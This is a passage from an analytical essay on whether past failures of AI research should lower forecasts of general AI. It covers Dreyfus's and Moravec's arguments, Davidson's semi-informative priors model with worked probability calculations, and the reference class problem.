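| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Success | Success |
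| Complex formal problems | Chess, go | Very limited success | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat a leading go professional in 2016 |
| Informal activities | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | None | Neural networks do all three, with some errors |

Hubert Dreyfus's general prediction, that the optimism of 1965 would fade as the difficulties mounted, came true within a decade. He was also right that nobody would get machines to understand language by listing facts and writing rules for using them. But that argument is about symbolic AI, and it has much less force against a network that learns from examples. He and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools, one that relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and another that relied on statistics and took learning as its model.

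The last two rows of the table count against Dreyfus. He had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat him. Deep Blue later beat the world champion largely by counting out possible moves, at a speed that nobody in 1965 had planned for. One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned which moves looked promising, and the program searched mainly among those. Dreyfus was right that a good player needs something like zeroing in as well as counting out, but a digital computer could do both.

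Language models also avoid Bar-Hillel's circle of meanings, because no word needs an exact meaning before the model can start work on another. A model represents each word in a passage as a long list of numbers, then adjusts the lists based on the other words, repeating this through many layers. In Bar-Hillel's story, the earlier words "toy" and "box" shift the numbers for "pen" toward the meaning "playpen". Nobody has to write a rule about the sizes of pens, because the model learns these adjustments during training by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

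Muehlhauser suggests that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant one running symbolic programs. Most of Dreyfus's arguments hold up on that reading, but his conclusion does not. He wrote that digital computers lack ambiguity tolerance "by definition", that they were near the limit of what they could do, and that truly intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. Armstrong and colleagues are right to count this as overconfidence, because today's neural networks run on digital chips.

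Seymour Papert of MIT pointed out the weakness in Dreyfus's argument at the time. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert was roughly right about language, but the field took about half a century to find the algorithm. For a forecaster in 1965, Dreyfus was the better guide to the next few decades and Papert to the years after that.

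### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec contributed most to the case that the machines were too weak. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argues that AI improves at about the same pace as the computers available to its researchers. He measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and estimated the brain's equivalent by scaling up from the retina.

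1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, or 10 million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

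The third step is the doubtful one, because it scales by volume. Moravec gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would make the brain only 1,000 times the retina and the answer 100 times smaller. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an earlier estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second (10^13). He supports the higher figure with Deep Blue, which he rates at 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. This support is weak because it assumes that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec calls plausible but has not measured separately. Mitchell mentions a later review, which concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. These estimates all lie between 10^12 and 10^15, and the computers of the 1950s fell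 short of even the lowest by a factor of about 100 million.

Moravec says the earliest electronic computers did a few thousand calculations per second. Suppose one did 10,000. By an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, training Grok 4, a language model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The early computer would need

5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^4 = 5 × 10^22 seconds,

or about 1.6 million billion years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

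Memory fell just as far short. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Storing them at 16 bits each would fill the nine-kilobyte memories of about 38 million IBM 701s. Moravec estimates the brain's memory at 100 trillion bytes, one for each connection between neurons, which would fill about 11 billion 701s.

The shortage of computing power also lasted longer than the general history of computing suggests. Moravec recalls that AI and robotics researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS until around 1990. Computers improved in those years, but researchers mostly took the gain as lower prices. A million-dollar machine of the 1970s had about the same power as a mid-1980s workstation that cost tens of thousands. In the 1990s the power available to robotics grew to 100 MIPS, and robots started to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. If this is right,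 much of the work from 1970 to 1990 repeated one experiment on equally weak machines, and the failures should not count as many separate tests of the problem.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and he was about right on speed. A graphics card that Nvidia began selling in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly 10^14 simple arithmetic operations per second. But it has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than he estimated for the brain. The card is also not enough by itself to make a humanlike robot, so the hardware cannot have been the only thing missing.

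### Why the methods changed too

If hardware was the obstacle, the old programs should have started working once computers were fast enough. Most didn't, and researchers replaced them with programs that learn. The hardware explanation has to account for this.

Moravec argues that faster machines change which method works best. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were small, and people refined them by hand for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses, and it had so many settings that learning adjusted them better than a programmer could. Programs that read print changed in this way. In the late 1980s, they ran on 10-MIPS computers, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and learned very little. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

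Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made this a general rule in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that used growing computing power had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but their programs later stopped improving, and simpler methods based on search or learning overtook them as computing became cheaper. His examples were chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision.

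On this view, the founders chose their method because their hardware was weak. A researcher with nine kilobytes of memory could not train a large network, so writing rules by hand was a sensible use of the machine, even though the method had no future. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same month, arguing that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Networks that recognize images, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture.

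Brooks has a point, and the need for data is another problem for the hardware explanation. In 1992, sixteen years after Harpy, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which handled several thousand words from any English speaker. It had far more computing power than Harpy, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. Mitchell likewise credits the rise of neural networks after 2010 to fast chips, better training methods and huge collections of data from the web, which a researcher in 1965 would have lacked even with a 2015 computer.

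### Old programs on new machines

One way to test the hardware explanation is to ask how each failed project would have gone on a much faster computer.

A faster computer would have helped the General Problem Solver (GPS) little on long problems, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. If three actions are worth trying at every step, a computer a trillion times faster would only raise a 20-step limit to about 45 steps, since 3^25 is close to a trillion. Everyday life includes much longer problems. Someone would also still have to write a new table for each kind of task.

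Cyc comes close to a real experiment because it kept the same approach while computers improved. If computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, the pace Moravec gives for the 1980s, a dollar bought about 10,000 times as much computing in 2004 as in 1984. Yet Cyc still could not learn on its own. Its progress depended on how fast people could write down what they knew, which faster chips did not speed up.

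The perceptron did much better. Today's networks still use Rosenblatt's idea of adjusting weights after each mistake, but they needed extra layers and a way to train those layers, which became widely known in the 1980s. Mitchell notes that even then, neural networks worked on fairly simple examples and could not scale up to complex problems until they had more data and faster chips. This case supports the hardware explanation most strongly, because researchers had most of the method about 25 years before they had machines that could make full use of it.

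The difficulty explanation has trouble with the same case. If understanding language needs fringe consciousness, shared human goals, or a body, then making a network larger should not have produced good translations. A defender can reply that the problem was hard in the way Shannon described. People could not state exactly what they do when they see or understand, so they could not write it as a program. Learning removed the need to state it, because training finds the network's settings from examples and nobody has to know what those settings mean. But training networks that large takes more computing power than anyone had before about 2010.

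Moravec's paradox fits both explanations, because it describes a difficulty the founders overlooked, and much of that difficulty is the amount of computing required. By Moravec's figures, copying the retina alone takes 1,000 times the computing power that most AI researchers had in 1985.

So premise 3 is only partly true. Translation, speech and pattern recognition projects failed because the available machines could run only the wrong methods. Those failures are weak evidence about what will happen now that both the machines and the methods have changed. The failures of GPS and Cyc are better evidence that general AI is difficult, since more computing power would not have saved them. But they are mainly evidence against programming intelligence by hand, which few people now propose as the whole route to AGI.

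### Effort and insight

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that need "grind" from problems that need "insight", or new ideas. Grind means applying work and money with reasonable confidence that they will be enough. The distinction is one of degree, but it matters for forecasting because people can predict grind fairly well and insight hardly at all. Computing power, for example, grew along a regular curve for decades through the grind of many thousands of engineers, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows what ideas the proof needs.

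Most forecasts that extrapolate computing power assume that once machines are fast enough, AGI will take only sustained work. Armstrong and colleagues say that forecasters must justify this assumption, and that few do so convincingly. Their main exception is whole brain emulation, a proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it in detail, which might succeed without anyone understanding how thought works.

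The founders expected to need insight, as the Dartmouth proposal and John McCarthy's later remark about Einsteins show. They underestimated how much laborious work had to come first. But the recent successes have needed larger machines and also new ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dates only from 2017.

Nobody knows how many more ideas AGI requires, but many researchers think it needs at least one. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, forecasts that extrapolate computing power will give dates that are too early, by an amount nobody can calculate. Otherwise, the failures before 2010 are almost irrelevant to the difficulty of AGI.

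### Are language models another first step?

In 2021, Mitchell gave GPT-3 as an example of the first-step fallacy because a commentator had called it a step toward general intelligence. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the argument has continued in several forms.

On the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI, GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4. Treating that increase as progress toward general AI assumes a continuum from narrow skills to human intelligence, which Dreyfus denied. Both models scored zero for long-term memory, and the total doesn't indicate whether more of the same work will close that gap or a new idea is needed. But Hendrycks and colleagues report the zero openly, so critics can check whether it changes. Feigenbaum and Feldman's definition of progress offered no such check. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable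 Intelligence* would also reject the continuum, since it denies that human intelligence is general. If it is right, a long list of further skills, rather than a single obstacle, may separate narrow skills from human ones.

A second version relies on puzzles. In "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), researchers at Apple gave language models the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle much like missionaries and cannibals. GPS had solved small versions of both half a century earlier. The models also did well on small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew, even though one simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi at every size. Success on easy cases did not appear to extend to harder ones.

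Alex Lawsen replied within days that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed. He also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. A tower of 15 disks takes 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 moves, and the models he tried could write a short program to print them. The first objection is decisive, but the second is weaker because accuracy had already fallen on some towers whose solutions were short enough to write out.

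Sutton himself makes a third version of the argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people have written and do not go on learning from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, much as learning programs overtook handwritten rules. He takes this view even though language models might seem to support his bitter lesson, since they are general, they learn, and they improve with more computing. Patel answered that imitation can be a starting point for learning from experience. Developers already train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer.

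The programs Dreyfus criticized in the 1960s each did one kind of task, such as playing chess or proving geometry theorems. A single language model translates, writes programs, answers riddles and explains jokes, and it can do many tasks its developers never planned for. Because the same method keeps working as the tasks change, the comparison of AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon is less convincing. This doesn't rule out an obstacle further on. Early translation researchers also solved many problems quickly, and Bar-Hillel observed that the few remaining problems were the hard ones.

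## How far a run of failures lowers the odds of success

If past projects failed because general intelligence is hard to build, we still have to decide how much to discount present promises. We can calculate part of the answer. Fifty years without AGI is much more likely if AGI is very hard to build than if it is easy, and the ratio of those two probabilities measures how strongly the failures favor "hard" over "easy".

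We assume for now that researchers have the same chance, *p*, of building AGI in any given year. The chance of 50 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^50. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the weight on each possible value of *p* by the probability of the evidence under that value, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100 percent. The table shows the results for a forecaster who started with equal weights on three values of *p*.

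| Yearly chance of AGI | Average wait | Chance of 50 years without AGI | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.08 | 33% | 5% |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.61 | 33% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.95 | 33% | 58% |

After fifty years of failed projects, anyone who began as optimistic as Simon or Minsky should have given up most of that optimism. But a forecaster who wondered whether AGI would take about a century or about a millennium has learned very little. If the two started at even odds, the millennium is now favored by only about 1.6 to 1. Moving the odds to 10 to 1 would take about 250 years of failure.

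The forecaster's estimated chance of AGI in the next year, averaged over the three values, falls from 2.0 percent to 0.7 percent. All of that fall comes from the shrinking weight on the 5 percent value. A forecaster who gave that value almost no weight to begin with would hardly need to change the estimate.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The choice of three values for *p* is arbitrary. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures and needs no calculus.

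1. Pick *p* at random between 0 and 1. Each year, pick another random number between 0 and 1, and count the year as a success if the number is below *p*. Each year then succeeds with chance *p*, as it should.
2. If the first *n* years all fail, then *p* is the smallest of *n* + 1 random numbers. Each of them is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. By the same argument, the chance of *n* + 1 failures is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing one by the other, the chance that another failure follows the first *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That leaves a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for success.

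In March 2021 Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied this rule to AGI. He worked for Open Philanthropy and wanted to know what a person should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing only two things each year: how much effort had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of success in the next one was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was

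65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80,

which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure as too high. In 1956, with no failures yet, Laplace's rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Very ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The early odds also depend on how much time counts as one attempt. The chance of AGI within the first ten years becomes 99 percent if each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, and 83 percent if each lasts two years.

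Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, defended Laplace's rule in the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He noted that the people at Dartmouth had been "gloriously optimistic", and quoted their proposal. The proposal did not promise a finished machine, so it is weak support for the even odds that Laplace's rule gives the first year. Sempere also argued that the choice of time unit soon stops mattering. For the years from 2028 to 2036, he got about 10 percent whether he counted in years or in days. Davidson agreed, but replied that by the time the choice stops mattering, Laplace's rule implies that AGI should almost certainly have arrived already.

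A similar dispute concerns buildings. Under Laplace's rule, a month-old building should stand for about another month, which Davidson considers absurd because most buildings last much longer. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* responds that this would be a reasonable guess for a person who had never seen another building. Both are right, because they assume forecasters who know different amounts. Nobody has seen AGI built before, but people have seen many hard research projects, and a forecast should use what they know about those.

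### A model with four inputs

Davidson therefore keeps the form of Laplace's rule and lets the forecaster choose four things that the rule fixes.

- The *first-trial probability*, *f*, is the chance one would have given to the first attempt before seeing any failure. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes*, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first opinion. The name comes from treating a prior belief as if it were a few imaginary observations. Laplace's rule amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *v* is 1.
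- The *start time* is when failures begin to count, normally 1956.
- The *trial* is the unit of effort that counts as one attempt, such as a year.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*). With one virtual success this is 1/(1/*f* + *n*), and the chances of failure multiply together and cancel just as they did for Laplace. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

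*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1).

The table gives that chance for several values of *f*. The middle columns compare the field's first 16 years with the 16 years after 2020. The last column updates the calculation to the end of 2026, assuming that nobody has built AGI by that date, and covers the ten years from then to the end of 2036. Some people already dispute that assumption.

| First-trial probability | 16 years, no failures yet | 16 years, after 64 failures | 10 years, after 70 failures |
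|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Sixty-four failures greatly reduce the estimate in the first row but barely change the one in the last. A forecaster who started at 1/300 thought there was an 82 percent chance of getting through 64 years without AGI, so its absence is not very surprising. The formula also limits the chance of AGI in the 16 years after 2020 to at most 16/80, or 20 percent, however large *f* was in 1956. The failures rule out high estimates but do little to lower moderate ones.

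Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely to arrive soon. In his model, anyone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5 percent must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. This weakens the argument from past failure, because such a low estimate depends mostly on an opinion about difficulty that one could have held in 1956, before most of the failures occurred.

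Waiting until the end of 2026 changes little except the length of the window. At *f* = 1/300, six more failures lower the chance of success in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of success over a full 16 years, now 2027 to 2042, is still 4.2 percent when rounded to two significant figures.

The same run of failures can appear to matter much more if a forecaster reports only a median date. With one virtual success, the median wait for AGI is *n* + 1/*f* − 1 years, so each year without AGI adds a year to the remaining wait. At *f* = 1/300, the median date was 2255 for a forecaster in 1956 and 2383 for one at the end of 2020. The date moved by 128 years, while the chance of AGI within 16 years of the forecast fell by less than one percentage point.

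### Where the first-trial probability comes from

So the result depends mainly on *f*, which nobody can observe. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, with a year as the trial.

| Reference class | Evidence | Value of *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | 11 successful examples, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
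| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten of these, it would be surprising for even one to arrive every 20 years | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history, with more weight on periods of fast progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts found that about 1 in 170 unsolved ones falls in a given year | About 1/170 |

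He considers the ambitious technologies the most informative of the four and the conjectures the least informative, even though the conjectures have the best data. The 11 examples are all successes, so their median of 75 years is too optimistic for projects in general. His conservative value of 1/300, which corresponds to a 25 percent chance of success within 100 years, allows for this.

He settled on a range for *f* from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all of the arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful illustrated summary, mistakenly gives his best guess for *f* as 4 percent, which is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when *f* is 1/300. If *f* were 4 percent, the chance by 2036 would be about 15 percent.

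Sempere suspected that Davidson had counted the failures twice. People regard AGI as highly ambitious partly because nobody has built it in 65 years, so a forecaster who lowers *f* because AGI seems ambitious has already taken some account of the 64 failures before lowering the estimate again for them. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all work. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too low. If so, the correct estimate is somewhat higher than his, and the failures explain more of the gap between that estimate and the original optimism.

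### When failures count for more

The conclusion that failures are weak evidence also depends on the number of virtual successes, *v*. A forecaster with a small *v* expects AGI to be either very easy or nearly hopeless, with little chance of anything in between. A few decades of failure then rule out "very easy" and leave "nearly hopeless". A forecaster with a large *v* is already confident about the difficulty, so failures change the estimate little.

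With *f* at 1/100, 50 failures lower the chance for the next year to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/150 if it is 1, and only to 1/105 if it is 10. The corresponding chances of AGI by 2036 are 2, 9 and 14 percent. Davidson finds the update much too large when *v* is 0.1 and much too small when it is 10, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. His reason is that nobody had the special knowledge needed to be sure in advance that AGI must be either very easy or very hard.

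Adding the possibility that AGI is impossible has a similar effect. Davidson described a forecaster who starts with 20 percent on "impossible" and 80 percent on Laplace's rule. Since the chance of 64 failures under Laplace's rule is only 1/65, the forecaster should end up about 94 percent sure that AGI is impossible, with about a 1 percent chance of seeing it by 2036. (Davidson's own figures were 92 percent and 1.6 percent, slightly different from what the formula gives.) A forecaster who started with *f* at 1/100 instead would have been less optimistic in 1956 but would end up more optimistic, with only 29 percent on "impossible" and a 6.3 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

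A long run of failures can justify a very low estimate of the odds of success, but only for someone who started out believing that AGI would come quickly or not at all. Some of AI's founders may have expected it to come quickly, but hardly any of them believed that it would never come if it didn't come soon. A forecaster today has no obvious reason to believe both.

The choice of start date has a modest effect on the estimate. Someone who believes that early machines were far too weak might count failures only from 2000, when, by one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Dropping the 44 earlier failures raises the chance of general AI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent at *f* = 1/300, and from 8.9 to 12 percent at *f* = 1/100.

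People have wanted to escape work since antiquity, so one could start counting failures in 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as an equal attempt, the chance of general AI by 2036 falls to about 0.2 percent. Davidson objects that technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, so an ancient year should count as much less than one trial. He weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. Each method reduces the seven millennia before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials, and at *f* = 1/300 the chance by 2036 rises back to about 3 percent.

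### Counting researchers and computing instead of years

A year in which ten people worked on AI was a different kind of attempt from a year in which 100,000 did, so Davidson tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI requires, and because an extra year of one person's work adds less to a large field than to a small one.

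If a field grows at a steady rate, it gets through the same number of these trials every year, and a field that grows faster gets through more. Research in the United States as a whole grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, and he took that as typical. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year for two decades. AI was therefore running through trials about 2.6 times as fast as a typical field. In the formula, 64 past trials become about 164, and 16 future ones become about 41:

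41 / (164 + 41 + 299) = 8 percent.

Past failures and future chances to succeed have both multiplied, but because *f* is small, the extra chances raise the estimate more than the extra failures lower it. The estimate for 2036 almost doubles, from 4.2 percent to 8 percent.

He made a similar calculation for computing power, counting each 1 percent increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system as a trial. He started with the amount one dollar would buy in 1956. By GPT-3 in 2020, the amount had grown by nearly 18 powers of ten, 11 from cheaper computing and the rest from larger budgets. He expected it to grow by about 3.3 more powers of ten by 2036 if the most expensive system cost $100 million, or 6.3 more if it cost $100 billion.

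To set the first-trial probability, he needed to know how much computing is worth as much as a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better methods cut the computing needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, a period in which the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he assumed that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computing. With *f* at 1/300 for a year, this puts the even-odds point about 28 powers of ten beyond the 1956 starting point. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

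3.3 / (17.7 + 3.3 + 28) = 7 percent

for the smaller budget, and 12 percent for the larger one.

Other versions of the computing model use biological estimates, such as the computing a brain does in 30 years of life (about 10^24 operations) or the computing done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history (about 10^41). These versions gave higher probabilities, partly because some start counting failures very late. Davidson averaged all the versions and put the chance of general AI by 2036 at 15 percent.

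The smaller budget was far too cautious. By 2025, Grok 4 had used more than 1,000 times as much computing as GPT-3, or three powers of ten, so nearly all the growth the budget allowed by 2036 happened in five years. If those trials also failed, the chance of success at the next power of ten drops only from about 2.1 to 2.0 percent. A forecaster who uses this model should care much more about how fast computing will grow than about the extra failures.

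### Eight percent by 2036

Davidson's overall estimate initially gave equal weight to years, research and computing, and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated the weights by Bayes' rule, which reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI likely by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
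| Weight on failures counting from about 2000 or later | None | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low column combines several cautious choices and the high column several bold ones, so he regards both as fairly extreme. He also calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Much of that drop comes from having five fewer years left.

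These forecasts are incomplete because they leave out how good AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and what researchers think. In 2021 Davidson believed this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. The systems of 2026 are much better, so the same omission could now make the figures too low.

### What if the chance is not constant?

Davidson admits that the chance of building AGI was not the same in 1957 as in 2020, but says the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of beliefs about how much effort AGI will take. One can judge that spread directly by asking whether a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century sounds right. He argues that another model with similar inputs would give similar answers, but does not claim to have proved it.

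AGI may instead consist of several parts that researchers must all complete. If there are two independent parts, each with an *f* of 1/101, the chance of finishing both within a century is still 25 percent, but the chance of finishing both in the first year is about 1 in 10,000, which is much more believable than 1 in 300. The chance of having both by the end of 2020 is (64/164)² = 15 percent, and by the end of 2036 it is (80/180)² = 20 percent. So if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, its chance of arriving in the next 16 years was about 5.3 percent, a little higher than the 4.2 percent for a single part. With 100 parts, Davidson gets 6.9 percent. When he requires up to ten steps in a fixed order, the yearly chance starts much lower, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

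These results agree only because each calculation leaves open how many parts were finished by 2020. If a forecaster in the two-part example knew that exactly one part was finished, the chance of success by 2036 would be 16/180, or 8.9 percent. If neither was finished, it would be 0.8 percent. Knowing whether one part is finished therefore changes the answer by a factor of 11, far more than 64 years of failure do at *f* = 1/300. Someone who thinks AGI still needs several unrelated breakthroughs has a good reason for a very low estimate, but that reason is separate from the length of the record.

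Failures can even raise the odds if the search has a known end. If a key is in one of 20 drawers, the chance of finding it is 1 in 20 in the first drawer, and 1 in 10 in the eleventh if the first ten were empty. Davidson considered a version in which AGI has an 80 percent chance of needing between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, with each of the 20 powers of ten equally likely. The chance that the next power of ten is enough starts at 4 percent, rises to about 4.5 percent after GPT-3, and is about 5 percent after Grok 4. He gives this version some weight. It is only as credible as the claim that repeating evolution's computation would probably be enough.

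Successive years may also be less separate than the model assumes. If AI research from 1970 to 1990 was closer to one long attempt, as Moravec's account suggests, then counting those 20 years as a single trial cuts the failures by 2020 from 64 to 45. The chance of general AI by 2036 then rises from 4.2 to 4.4 percent at *f* = 1/300, and from 8.9 to 10 percent at *f* = 1/100. The correction is small because *f* is already low, which is also why the failures themselves matter little. It would be larger at a higher *f*.

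### Reviewers and critics

Three academics reviewed the work before publication. Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that make readers search for them. The distinction matters here because a reader who sees only "8 percent" cannot tell how much that figure depends on the choice of *f*.

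Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt he had seen at the question, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people could easily think of more factors to add, such as a hostile government restricting research or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to AGI. He also thought the chance of success would need recalculating after each major breakthrough. Davidson accepted that his results were one perspective and that he had probably missed some considerations.

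The same reviewer objected mainly to using a single probability at all. A coin tested thousands of times and a coin never tossed can both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads, yet a sensible person might bet on them differently. An example from the exchange that followed shows how this difference can change a decision. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 in either case. AGI is far away in four of five equally plausible models, so preparing is worth only 3/5 on average, and a person who goes by averages will not prepare. But a person who wants to limit the worst possible regret will prepare, because preparing can turn out at most 1 worse than not preparing, while not preparing can turn out 2 worse than preparing.

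A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's summary, is blunter. The commenter denies that a "first trial" is a clear-cut thing with a sensible probability, and calls the model "useless" rather than semi-informative. The objection about first trials has a good answer, which is to choose *f* to fit the length of a trial. If a trial is a month, then keeping the chance of success within a century at 25 percent requires an *f* of about 1/3589. The 16 years after 2020 contain 192 trials and follow 768 failures, so the chance of success in those years is 192/(768 + 192 + 3588). This is again 4.2 percent, so the estimate does not depend on what happened in the first month of 1956.

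The complaint that the model contains little information is harder to answer. Davidson thinks it would be difficult to justify an *f* below 1/3000 or above 1/50, but even between those limits the chance of general AI by 2036 ranges from 0.5 to 12 percent. The model helps show how much the failures should change a starting opinion, but it is much less useful for choosing one.

He suggested testing the method by collecting the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the same formula to each, and seeing how often the predictions come true. The list would have to include the inventions that never arrived, which are the easiest to forget.

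## Choosing what to compare general AI with

Davidson took his starting probability for AGI from four reference classes and got a different probability from each. People who argue from past failure use another class, failed AI projects. Premise 4, that present efforts belong with those projects, is therefore a claim about which class a forecaster should use. Today's language models are AI projects, as the General Problem Solver (GPS) was, but they are also large engineering works and attempts at a long-sought invention, and those classes have different records of success.

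### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) with a patient named John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Smith then has a 90 percent chance of getting worse if he is compared with English people, but a 90 percent chance of getting better if he is compared with people who have tuberculosis. More cases of either kind would make the figures more exact but wouldn't resolve the conflict. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help, but there may not be any, since Smith may be the first such person to go to Madeira.

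The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works when one class is contained in another, as 50-year-old smokers are in 50-year-olds, but Smith's two classes only overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives a similar example, a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent judging by the whole crowd, 10 percent by the scouts, and 33 percent by the Canadians.

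Roth and Tolbert use Alfred to show that the evidence can leave the choice of class open. But the exact numbers in their example settle whether he paid, which no choice of class could do. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only ten people paid in total. Someone who paid must therefore be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 11 people had paid, the puzzle would return.

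Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most informative theories of probability have their own version of the problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith's chance of recovery given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are then answers to different questions, so they do not conflict. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because Smith still has to decide whether to go to Madeira.

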